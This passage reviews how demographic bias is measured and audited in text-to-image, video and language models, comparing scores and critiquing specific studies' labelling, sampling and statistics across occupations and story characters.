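Wei and colleagues did this for young Black women, with "young" meaning under 40. FLUX's neutral portraits were 36% female and 8.8% Black, and 1.9% showed young Black women. Multiplying the separate shares for young, Black and female portraits gives an expected 2.5%. With 1,000 portraits, the difference between 19 and an expected 25 could be chance. Stable Diffusion 3.5 provides clearer evidence that the combination is suppressed, with six portraits against an expected 23.

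Four other models produced no young Black women. They produced hardly any Black faces of either gender, so a separate race score would have caught the problem. Wan2.1's share of young Black women, 6.4%, exceeded the researchers' world estimate of 5.3% but was well below the 9.3% expected from multiplying its separate shares. Auditors therefore need to compare a group's share with both an outside reference and the product of the model's separate shares.

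For many combinations, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, use the largest deviation from the reference:

MPR = max |E_outputs[c(x)] − E_reference[c(x)]|

Here c(x) marks whether image x belongs to a group or combination, E is the average over a set of images, and the maximum is taken over every marking rule on the auditor's list. In the version used for most of the experiments, the rules assign +1 or −1 to combinations of attributes. The score is then twice the largest total variation distance across the allowed sets of attributes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

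In one test, FairDiffusion was set up to balance gender alone. It reduced Stable Diffusion's gender score by 77%, from 1.18 to 0.27. When the score also covered age and race, the drop was only 30%, from 1.89 to 1.32.

A maximum doesn't show how many other groups are skewed, and it tends to rise as more groups are added, partly because more comparisons produce larger chance deviations. Jung and colleagues note that 27 attributes would create more than seven billion combinations, too many to measure individually. An auditor should fix a short list of groups in advance. Scores for variety within one picture, such as Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's entropy for groups of people, measure something different.

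### Scores for how a model describes people

The scores above count who appears. To measure how a model describes people in text, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (*More of the Same*, 2025) look for words that are significantly more common for one gender. They compare a word's odds of appearing in texts about women with its odds in texts about men. Because rare words can produce extreme ratios by chance, the researchers stabilize the estimate using word frequencies from general English and from the generated texts. They compare texts within each occupation so that "doctor" doesn't count as a male word just because more of the doctors are men.

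Their Subset Representational Bias Score then tests whether differences that appear when a prompt names a gender also appear when it doesn't:

1. The model writes about, say, "a doctor who is a woman" and "a doctor who is a man". The significant words from these texts form two reference lists, F and M.
2. The model writes about "a doctor" with no gender in the prompt. Software sorts these texts by pronouns and titles and finds the significant words for each gender.
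3. Another program represents every word as a vector, a list of numbers that places words used in similar contexts close together.

For a list of words S from step 2, the distance to a reference list A is

d(S‖A) = (1/|S|) · Σ min (1 − cos(v, u))

The formula takes each word v in S, finds the nearest word u in A, and averages these distances. The score is

Δ(S‖F, M) = d(S‖F) − d(S‖M)

The score is a set of words' distance to F, the words for women whose gender the prompt named, minus its distance to M, the corresponding words for men. It runs from −2 to 2, with negative scores for words closer to F and positive scores for words closer to M. For example, if the words for women whose gender the prompt didn't name have distances of 0.2 to F and 0.5 to M, they score −0.3. If the corresponding words for men score +0.2, the gap between the genders is 0.5. Equal scores would mean no gendered difference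 by this measure.

The score cannot show whether a difference is harmful. Mickel and colleagues point out that a difference could come from harmless pairs such as "wife" and "husband", so someone has to read the words in context. To make this easier, a poster on the same work groups words with similar meanings into clusters and lists those at least 50% more prevalent for one gender. Another weakness is that the vectors come from human writing and can carry gender associations themselves.

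The method also leaves out the most lopsided occupations. It needs at least 100 texts per gender, and the researchers dropped any job in which one gender had less than 10% of the texts. A model that never wrote about male nurses would get no score for nurses, so this score can't replace a count of who appears.

### A minimum set to report

No single score covers all of these faults, but a short report can:

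1. The counts for every prompt, including unclear cases and refusals. Other researchers can calculate any other score of who appears from these.
2. The average signed and absolute gaps, with the reference named for each.
3. The shift and slope, with the centre, the weights and a plot of all occupations.
4. The average share of the most common group within each prompt, next to the same figure for the reference. For race, entropy is a useful addition.
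5. A table of combinations such as gender by race, with observed shares, expected shares and the largest gap from the reference.
6. For text, the significant words for each group, with examples in context. The bias score is optional, but the words are not.

Each summary score needs a confidence interval. If the audit can report only one headline result, the shift and slope together are the best choice, because they distinguish a model that adds women everywhere from one that adds them only where people already expect them.

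## What audits of image models have found

Most audits have found that image generators show too many men and too many white people in pictures of workers. The size of this excess is much less certain, because errors by a single labelling program can account for a large part of it. Most of the published figures are also for models that their developers have since replaced.

### Stable Diffusion in 2022

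Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) carried out one of the first audits of Stable Diffusion, in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They generated 100 images for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation, and compared the results with US workforce statistics for 2021. The model depicted all the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women. White people made up 99% of the software developers in the images, compared with 56% of those in the workforce.

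In the US workforce, a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white, but Stable Diffusion showed mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. A model that only exaggerated workforce differences would not have reversed this one. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the images instead follow the prestige of the job, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

The labels came from CLIP, which is also a core component of Stable Diffusion, so an association built into CLIP could affect both the pictures and the labels. The researchers averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of real photographs for each gender and race, then gave each generated face the label of the closest average. They also set out to show striking cases, and chose some occupations because their workforces were already lopsided. Their audit is good evidence that extreme skews occurred, but not of how common they were.

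The same study also tested DALL-E, to which OpenAI had added measures against stereotyping. Occupation prompts produced people of varied skin tone and gender, but other prompts still produced stereotypes. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the picture showed her listening to someone else. The study reported individual examples from the first page of results, without counts. Still, they show that audits testing only occupations can miss stereotypes, because those are the prompts a developer is most likely to have corrected.

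Later audits covered more models and more jobs, including 146 jobs in *Stable Bias*. The direction of the skew also varies more now. For example, 83 of the 100 surgeons that FLUX.1-dev generated were women.

### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

*Newer Is Not Fairer* tested whether successive versions of one model improved. The researchers chose ten historically male and ten historically female occupations and wrote five prompts for each, such as "a headshot of a judge". They generated 20 images per prompt with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, 8,000 in total, and labelled them with DeepFace.

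Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. Women's share of the workforce averages about 50% across the 20 occupations, so the choice of jobs doesn't explain this imbalance.

| Version | Men | Gap in women, all jobs (points) | Gap in women, historically female jobs (points) | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 | −41.1 | 56.7% |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | −39.8 | 57.1% |
| XL | 81.0% | −31.2 | −45.9 | 60.7% |
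| 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | −26.0 | 62.0% |

The gaps are differences from the US workforce. The range of 20 to 46 points in the paper's abstract combines the two columns. Some individual gaps are much larger. Women were 31% of the hair stylists generated by Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 92% of real ones, and 17% of the teachers generated by version 2.1, compared with 74% of real ones.

Versions 1.5 and 2.1 had almost the same share of men, XL had a larger share, and 3 Medium had a smaller one. The researchers call XL's position a "deployment gap", because many people use a version that is more skewed than both its predecessor and its successor. In 3 Medium, women made up 55% of teachers and social workers, far more than in the earlier versions, but men made up 98% of pilots, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions. The share of white people rose with every version.

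### How much of the gap is labelling error

The researchers argue that only an implausibly large labelling error could explain so many men, but DeepFace made errors of about that size in Doh and colleagues' test. It mislabelled about half the women in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a quarter of those in images from version 3.5, but hardly any men.

The results for nurses also suggest that DeepFace mislabelled many women as men. It labelled 40% of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses as men, but Vandewiele and colleagues found no men when they labelled 500 portraits of nurses from the same model by hand. The two studies used different prompts and settings, so some of that 40% may have been labelled correctly.

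If DeepFace correctly labeled only 60% of women across the whole audit, the share of men would fall from 76.4% to about 61%, and the average gap to the workforce from about 27 points to 11. In the historically female jobs, where *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports 57.6% men, about 71% of the people would be women. The male majority in those jobs would disappear even if DeepFace missed just 15% of women.

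One of the researchers checked 50 images and disagreed with only two of DeepFace's labels, whereas a 60% recognition rate would have produced about eight disagreements. But with a sample of 50, the error rate could still be as high as 13%. If every error were a woman labelled as a man, the true share of men would be about 63%. Men remain the majority overall in both calculations, but neither supports the claim that they are the majority in historically female jobs.

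The comparison between versions is also doubtful, because DeepFace may recognise women more easily in pictures from newer models. If women made up 40% of the people in pictures from both versions 2.1 and 3.5, the recognition rates from Doh and colleagues' test would give measured shares of 21% and 31%. The audit's figures are similar, at 23% for version 2.1 and 30% for 3 Medium, so the apparent improvement could come largely from better recognition, although 3 Medium and 3.5 are different models. Better recognition can't explain the results for pilots, where the newest version showed fewer women.

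DeepFace also ran with face detection set to optional, so it gave a label even when it found no face. The researchers report that it found a face in every image, but a complete set of labels doesn't prove that under this setting. Faces may well have been small or turned away in images generated from prompts that asked for someone "at work".

### Seeds, intervals and the comparison with GPT-image-1

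The 95% interval printed for the 76.4% figure is 75.1% to 78.7%, which is not centred on 76.4%. Its width fits a sample of about 2,000 images, the number for one version. For 8,000 independent images, the interval would be 75.5% to 77.3%.

The images were not independent, however, because the researchers reused the same 20 random seeds for every prompt and version. Each seed produced 100 images per version. If images with the same seed had a correlation of just 0.05, the effective sample size for a version would drop from 2,000 to about 340, and the margin of error would grow from 1.9 points to 4.5. The real correlation is unknown. Sharing seeds can't explain a 26-point distance from an even split, but it makes the four-point difference between versions 1.5 and XL uncertain.

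All four versions generated images of 512 by 512 pixels, but Stability AI designed the two newer ones, XL and 3 Medium, for 1,024 by 1,024. Those two may behave differently at that size.

The researchers also generated 100 images with GPT-image-1, an OpenAI model from 2025, covering five occupations.

| Occupation | Men, four Stable Diffusion versions | Men, GPT-image-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 97–100% | 80% |
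| Construction worker | 97–100% | 100% |
| Firefighter | 94–100% | 70% |
| Cleaner | 80–92% | 65% |
| Nurse | 35–42% | 35% |

The plan was to use the five occupations in which Stable Diffusion was most skewed. This favours GPT-image-1, because its most skewed occupations may be different. The list also doesn't quite follow the plan, since it includes nurses but leaves out engineers, who were 96% to 97% men.

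According to *Newer Is Not Fairer*, 68.5% of GPT-image-1's images showed men, compared with 84.5% of Stable Diffusion's. The first figure must be wrong, because 68.5% of 100 images is not a whole number. The five shares in the table average 70%.

The researchers described the difference as small because Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.080. For a difference d between two groups, the measure is

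V = d · √(q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)))

where q is the fraction of all images that come from one of the groups and p is the share of men in both groups together. With 100 images in one group and 2,000 in the other, q(1 − q) is tiny, which makes V small whatever the models do. A 16-point difference gives a V of about 0.09 with these group sizes and 0.19 with equal ones. The percentage-point difference is easier to interpret. Using the corrected 70%, it is about 14 points, with a margin of error of nine.

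GPT-image-1 probably showed fewer men in these five jobs. But it received only one of the five prompts and made larger pictures, which DeepFace may label more accurately, so the comparison isn't enough to rank the models in general.

The most reliable findings are for jobs where nearly every picture shows a man. In all four Stable Diffusion versions, DeepFace classified at least 94% of programmers, firefighters, engineers and construction workers as men. Even if it mislabeled 40% of women as men, the true share of men would be at least 90%. Women were also scarce among scientists, making up at most 30% even after the same correction, well below the workforce figure the researchers used.

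### When instructions for diversity overshoot

Users can try to correct a skew by asking for diversity in the prompt. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models and five occupations. They generated ten images from a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and ten from a version that also asked the model to "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". At least two people labelled each image. The table shows some of the largest changes and one in the opposite direction. The shares of white people are calculated only among people labelled Asian, Black or white.

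| Model and occupation | Women, plain | Women, with instruction | White, plain | White, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 Image, CEO | 0% | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| Grok-2 Image, software engineer | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Imagen 4.0, software engineer | 0% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Imagen 4.0, CEO | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, CEO | 56% | 33% | 100% | 60% |

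With the instruction, two models replaced one uniform set of images with another. Grok-2 Image went from showing ten male software engineers to showing ten female ones, and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo went from showing only white women as nurses to showing only Black women.

The way Raza and colleagues sent the instruction probably contributed. The instruction was to produce diversity across a batch, but their published code requests one image at a time. A model making a single picture can't balance it against the other nine and can only make it less typical. If the model makes the same change every time, the set becomes uniform again. Software that chose a gender at random before each request could produce a mixture.

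With ten images per set, a change from 0% to 100% is far too large to be due to chance, but the fall in the share of women in FLUX.1-dev's CEO images, from 56% to 33%, could easily be. The experiment shows that a diversity instruction can overshoot badly, but its estimates for individual occupations are rough.

### Automatic scores and human ratings

In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared automatic bias scores with people's judgements. They wrote 1,057 prompts about 151 occupations in English and German and generated four images per prompt with each of five models, 21,140 in all. Visitors to a website then saw a set of up to four images from each of two unnamed models and voted on which set was less biased, which had better image quality and which matched the prompt better.

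The researchers converted 459 such comparisons into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. DALL-E 3 ranked best on bias with 1,114 points, followed by Midjourney v6.1 with 1,024. The 90-point gap means voters would prefer DALL-E 3 to Midjourney about 63% of the time, ignoring ties. DALL-E 3 also had the best automatic scores for both gender and ethnicity.

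Further down the ranking, the agreement was weaker. FLUX.1-dev had a nearly even gender split on simple English prompts but came fourth of five in the ratings. This may be because voters judged gender and ethnicity in a single question, and 87% of its faces were white. In the English comparisons alone, Midjourney finished ahead of DALL-E 3 despite more skewed shares, but its 11-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of the time, so the two were practically tied.

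People's votes are a poor check on the automatic scores here. Four images are too few to reveal most skews, and Klassert and colleagues defined bias by how the people shown compared with "existing societal expectations". Under that definition, a voter who expects nurses to be women could prefer four female nurses to a mixed set.

The automatic scores may also overstate imbalance because they rely on few images per prompt. DALL-E 3 scored 0.195 for gender on a scale where 0 means an even split and 0.5 means only one gender. With four images per prompt, a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.19 by chance. If the researchers calculated the score prompt by prompt, DALL-E 3 was about as balanced as the test could show.

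Klassert and colleagues found that white faces rose from 68% to 97% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images when the prompts were in German instead of English, so an audit in English can miss much of what German-speaking users see. They also compared gender shares in the images with German employment statistics and found no general exaggeration of real gender imbalances, although the occupations they tested matched the official categories only loosely.

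### Pictures of several people

A set of pictures can be balanced overall even if each picture shows people from only one group. For example, in a set of 100 pictures of four nurses each, 25 might show only white nurses, 25 only Black nurses, 25 only Asian nurses and 25 only Indian nurses. Each group would then make up a quarter of the 400 nurses.

Experiments by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön show that a method for reducing bias can produce this result. They generated 4,500 pictures per method with FLUX.1-dev, using 30 occupations and groups of two to four people, and calculated two scores. The first is the entropy of gender and race within a picture, scaled so that 0 means everyone belongs to the same group and 1 means the people are as varied as possible. The second is the deviation ratio, which pools all the faces and measures the largest departure from equal shares:

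DR = max |share of group − 1/C| / (1 − 1/C)

where C is the number of groups. A ratio of 0 means equal shares and 1 means that everyone belongs to one group.

| Method | Variety within a picture | Deviation ratio, race | Deviation ratio, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.608 |
| One correction for the whole picture | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.434 |
| Separate correction for each person | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.504 |

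Without correction, the largest of the four racial groups made up about 81% of all faces. *Embedding Arithmetic*, the method in the second row, shifts the model's representation of the prompt towards one demographic group. With this method, each racial group made up between 19% and 31% of all faces, but variety within pictures fell by nearly half because the same shift applied to everyone in a picture.

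The researchers' own method locates each person while the model is still generating the picture, assigns that person a random gender and race, and applies a separate correction to that part of the picture. It increased variety within pictures and was second best on overall racial balance. Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large followed the same pattern. The 65 people surveyed rated the method's pictures as more diverse than those from the alternatives in about 89% of their judgements.

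The researchers acknowledge that the high variety score partly follows from the method, because assigning people to groups at random is bound to produce mixed pictures. The method also ignores what the user wanted, so if asked for "four male doctors", it would still distribute them across genders.

Stereotypes can also appear in a model's pictures of two people but not in its portraits of one. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön cite a test by Wan and Chang in which over 74% of DALL-E 3's pictures of two people with contrasting identities showed gender stereotypes about occupations. The model's pictures of one person sometimes went against these stereotypes.

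### What OpenAI and Google publish

The most detailed developer figures in this section come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that ChatGPT introduced in March 2025. OpenAI repeated prompts such as "a doctor" 20 times and compared the results with DALL-E 3's. Its figures for pictures of one person are below.

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
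|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI concluded that the new generator was less biased on all of its metrics but still favoured men. For 54% of prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. Results for race improved overall, but the share of East Asian people fell, including in pictures of groups, where it dropped from 13% to 4%.

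The card pools all prompts, so it doesn't show which jobs were skewed or how far the images for each job differed from the workforce. If the prompts included many male-dominated jobs, even a model that matched the workforce exactly would produce a high share of men.

DALL-E 3 appears in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Source | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, pictures of one person | 90% | 86% |
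| Klassert and colleagues, English prompts | 43% | about 50% |
| Raza and colleagues, plain prompts | 4% | 36% |

The tests used different occupations and racial categories, and the last row rests on only 50 images, but these differences can hardly explain a range from 4% to 90%. OpenAI may have changed DALL-E 3's prompt rewriter between tests or used different instructions in ChatGPT and in its service for developers. A result for "DALL-E 3" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how and when the model was accessed and what the rewritten prompts were.

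In 2025 OpenAI named entropy and variety across repeated pictures as its key metrics for future progress. Neither metric appears in its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) or in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026). Both cards report tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the later card, 1.09% of these prompts got a forbidden image past the main model's safeguards, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. These tests score each output separately, so they can't detect a demographic skew. OpenAI may measure demographic shares internally, but these cards don't report them.

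Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) likewise gives human ratings for text rendering, editing and other abilities, but no demographic results. Google's *Veo*, a report on the video generator Veo 3, describes a suitable test but doesn't give the numerical results. Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions and labelled the people's perceived gender, age and skin tone. It reports only that the model appears to favour lighter skin when the prompt doesn't specify race.

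Evidence on the current leading image models is thin. *Newer Is Not Fairer* and the study by Klassert and colleagues both came out in 2026, but the newest closed model in either was GPT-image-1, from 2025. None of the audits in this section measured who appears in pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5 or Gemini 3 Pro Image. The older results are a good reason to test these models, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how skewed the newer models are.

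### Generated video

There is even less independent evidence on video. Kapwing's *AI Diversity Report* covers four video generators as of October 2025: Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2, Kling and Hailuo Minimax. Kapwing sells video software that gives customers access to other companies' models. Its researchers asked for up to 25 workers in a single video, such as "25 CEOs", and labelled everyone whose gender and race they could make out.

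Men made up 89.16% of the CEOs the models generated. Women made up 21.62% of the generated lawyers, compared with 41.2% of lawyers in the workforce. The share of women was about nine percentage points below the workforce figure across all high-paying jobs and seven points below it in low-paying jobs. White people made up 77% of the generated workers in high-paying jobs and 54% in low-paying ones. Sora 2, however, overrepresented women among dishwashers by 53 percentage points.

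Kapwing doesn't state how many videos it made, but judging by its percentages, it seems to have made very few. The smallest counts that give 21.62% and 89.16% are 8 women among 37 lawyers and 74 men among 83 CEOs. Those totals would fit one video per model for each job. Since people in the same scene are not independent draws, the results for individual jobs could change considerably with another set of videos.

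## What audits of language models have found

When a prompt names a job but not a gender, older language models write mostly about men, while most models audited since 2023 write mostly about women. But plumbers and carpenters are still mostly men, and talking animals are almost never female. Black workers are nearly absent from one very large set of invented workers.

### From mostly men to mostly women

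*Bias Out-of-the-Box* examined GPT-2 in 2021, when it was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face. It found that GPT-2 associated more occupations with male pronouns than with female ones, according to Mickel and colleagues. They also report that Mattern and colleagues found GPT-3 matched men with male-dominated jobs and women with female-dominated ones, and that in 2023 Kotek and colleagues found the same pattern in four public models.

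These early studies put gendered words or names in the prompt, or offered pronouns to choose from, so their figures aren't directly comparable with later counts of who appears in stories.

Shieh and colleagues counted characters in stories that five chat models wrote between August and November 2023. When the prompt described no difference in power, women appeared at about 1.07 times their census share. Mickel and colleagues later found a larger overrepresentation of women in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, with 100 texts per prompt. On average, all three models wrote about more women than men, and the share of women was higher than in the workforce.

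In male-dominated jobs, GPT-3.5 often produced few women, whereas GPT-4o mini mostly produced women. The exceptions were manual jobs such as technician, plumber, janitor and carpenter, where the share of women hardly changed. The models also added women in female-dominated jobs, so those jobs did not become more balanced. Non-binary people never appeared in GPT-3.5's or Llama's texts, and GPT-4o mini's texts included none for 35 of the 63 occupations.

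*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) is only weak evidence against this. It reports a modest skew towards men in 360 job stories by GPT-3.5, but an evenly balanced model could easily produce its count of 188 men and 172 women by chance. The stories also covered a deliberate mix of male-dominated, balanced and female-dominated jobs in four countries, with only ten stories for each job in each country.

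### Ten models and 106 occupations

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models can include more women in their output while still reproducing stereotypes. They asked ten models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, all at default settings, to write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations. Each model did this 75 times per occupation, in a new session each time, producing 7,950 stories.

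The prompt asked for the main character's full name, and software inferred gender from that name. The researchers checked 3,000 stories by hand and found that 98.8% of the labels were right, so labelling error is too small to explain the results. But asking for a full name pushes the model to specify a gender, which it might otherwise have left open.

Women typically made up 65% to 80% of a model's characters. In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the characters were women, while only five occupations had at least 80% men. The median occupation was less than 20% male in every model, compared with 47.3% in the US workforce.

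The occupations nevertheless fell in a familiar order. The table shows six of the ten models. A higher Kendall's tau means closer agreement with the reference order.

| Model | Men, compared with workforce (points) | Tau with workforce | Tau with stereotype ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −28.4 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | −21.8 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
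| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −19.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | −19.0 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −17.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the workforce, but the differences were modest. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o put 78% of pairs of occupations in the same order as the ratings and 77% in the same order as the workforce. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the widest gap, with 73% and 67%.

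Some of this gap may come from how job titles were matched. The ratings list "writer" and "author" separately, but the labour statistics have one figure for both. Such merged categories make the workforce ranking coarser, which could lower its tau for every model. The agreement among the ten models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since all ten were compared with the same two lists. It is safer to conclude that the models kept a conventional ordering of jobs than that they follow beliefs rather than facts.

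### Whether post-training is the cause

Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra women come from post-training, in which developers may have tried to correct an earlier lean towards men. Their evidence is a comparison with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without such training, which wrote about men in 82.0% of its stories.

That comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training because GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on older text and far less of it. It was never trained to follow instructions, so it treats a request for a story as text to continue. Any of these differences could affect who appears in the stories.

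A better test compares the same model before and after each stage of post-training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model at every stage. The stages are:

1. The base model, which has only learned to predict text.
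2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.
3. Preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
4. Reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that software can check.

The researchers generated 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. They reported how much each stage multiplied the odds that a worker was a woman, compared with the base model. The last column applies these multipliers to a hypothetical occupation in which the base model makes half the workers women.

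| Stage | Odds of a woman, compared with base | Women, if the base model gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 70% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 76% |

Post-training increased the share of women in OLMo 3's outputs, but in a preliminary test the base model's share was already higher than the workforce figures in nearly all of the 84 occupations. A base model from 2025 may have learned this tendency from web text written by earlier chatbots, which GPT-2 could not have done, but the experiment didn't test this.

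The largest increase, the jump to 2.31, is also the least certain, because some of it could come from a change of prompt. The base model can't follow instructions, so it received the start of a first-person description to complete, while the later versions were asked for a story. Among the later versions, which all received the same prompt, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 from first to last (3.14/2.31).

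The example answers used in fine-tuning also don't offer an obvious explanation. Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female than male words in them, and most of the 15 occupations were more often associated with men.

The odds ratios also suggest how a model can add women in every occupation and still keep its stereotypes. If training multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor in every occupation, the occupations' ranking by share of women can't change. A factor of 3.14 raises a 50% share to 76%, but a 5% share to only 14%. The real factor will vary between jobs, but a constant factor fits both Chen and colleagues' rankings and the manual jobs that stay male. OLMo 3 also produced a surplus of women except in the most heavily male occupations.

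### Personas with a stated gender and ethnicity

In a persona audit first released in 2025 as *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.1 to "Generate a profile for" a worker in each of 41 US occupations. Each profile had seven fields, including gender and ethnicity, so the researchers didn't have to infer either one.

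The paper reports more than 1.5 million personas, but its stated design of 10,000 per occupation from each of three models and 1,000 from DeepSeek adds up to about 1.27 million. Either number is enough to estimate how each model responds to this prompt, but the audit used only one prompt, and another wording might give different shares. A form with an ethnicity field may also lead a model to account for diversity in a way that a story request would not.

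In most occupations, the models gave nearly every worker the same gender. They showed too many women among engineers, software developers and biologists, and too many men among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. Mickel and colleagues' audit also found a split between professional and manual jobs.

Race varied more between models. Gemini spread its personas over more racial groups than the other three models did, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic, and the other models had similar shares. About half of housekeepers in the workforce are Hispanic. The share of nurses who were Hispanic was 90 percentage points higher in Mistral's personas than in the workforce, and the share of biologists who were Asian was 87 points higher.

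Averaged over occupations and models, Hispanic workers' share of the personas was 17 percentage points above their share of the workforce, and Asian workers' share was 12 points above. White workers were underrepresented by 31 points and Black workers by nine. The figure for white workers is partly an artefact, because US statistics can count a person as both white and Hispanic, while fewer than 1% of the personas had more than one label.

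Black workers make up about 11% of a typical occupation, so a shortage of nine percentage points means that most of them are missing from the personas. The researchers' ordinary regressions put the Black share of personas in such an occupation at 2.2% for Gemini, 0.7% for GPT-4, 0.5% for Mistral and less than 0.1% for DeepSeek. Their preferred regression puts all four below 0.4%. Black personas appeared in substantial numbers in only a few jobs, such as the security guards and bus drivers generated by GPT-4.

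### Why two results for women have opposite signs

The same audit reports that the models show too many women on average, but its regression on all four models together puts women 6.1 points below their workforce share. One reason is that the researchers centred the regression at about 36% women, which corresponds to a male-dominated job. The models exaggerate the gender imbalance in such jobs, so the fitted curve runs below women's actual share of the workforce there.

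That can't be the whole explanation, because the separate regressions for three of the four models are positive at about the same point. The regression method also matters. The table gives the fitted share of women under the researchers' preferred method and under an ordinary regression.

| Model | Preferred method | Ordinary regression | 95% interval, ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | 47% | 36–58% |
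| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 46% | 30–62% |
| Mistral Medium | 43% | 46% | 31–62% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28% | 37% | 27–49% |

With the ordinary regression, the estimates for all four models are above 36%, although every interval extends down to about 36% or lower. With the preferred method, only Gemini's estimate is below 36%. The four preferred estimates average about five points above the workforce share, so the combined figure of −6.1 does not summarize them. It probably reflects how the method weighted the occupations and models.

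The negative result is weak evidence that these models leave women out. The conclusion of the paper's 2026 version lists women among the over-represented groups. The evidence for the exaggeration is stronger, since all four curves show it.

### Female characters in animal stories

Finkley and colleagues tested stories about talking animals because they expected developers to have paid less attention to these characters than to doctors or flight attendants. They gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store, and asked for up to three more sentences. They ran each combination of seven animals, four settings and two or three temperatures 50 times.

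The table shows how the models and a group of human writers referred to the animal. The last column leaves out stories with "it", "they" or no pronoun.

| Writer | No gender | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine, among gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
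| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Human writers | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

In audits of stories about workers, GPT-4o wrote mostly about women in Chen and colleagues' study, and the OLMo 3 versions that Gadhia and colleagues tested also leaned towards women. Yet both models made far more animals male than female, so the surplus of women in their job stories does not reflect a general preference for female characters.

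Temperature made little difference, but the study tested only a narrow range, mostly 0.75 to 1.25, where temperature only slightly changes a very uneven split. The story's setting mattered slightly more. Masculine characters appeared in 31.6% of river stories and 45.8% of store stories.

### Whether avoiding gender is fair

An animal called "it" doesn't reinforce any belief about men or women, and a reader can imagine it as male or female. If a model avoided gender in every story, an audit would find no gender skew in its characters. But these models avoid gender only some of the time. A child who heard 100 of their stories would meet about 41 male animals and two female ones, and the other 57 wouldn't offset that difference.

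Finkley and colleagues go further and argue that relying on neutrality can make the bias worse. Their best evidence is that the models seem to avoid gender most often where people would choose "she". In river stories, the models left 89% of cats without a gender, while human writers left 53% without one and made cats female more often than any other animal. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh, the senior researcher, calls it a hypothesis that developers made the models neutral on purpose, since outsiders can't see how companies train most of them.

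Of the six models, OLMo 3 avoided gender most often and had the most balanced split among the animals it did gender. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often and had one of the most lopsided splits. If each model assigned a gender to every animal at its current male-to-female ratio, about 95% of the animals would be male. Gender-neutral animals make this imbalance harder to see in the overall counts, but assigning them a gender would not by itself produce many more female characters.

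### How good the human baseline is

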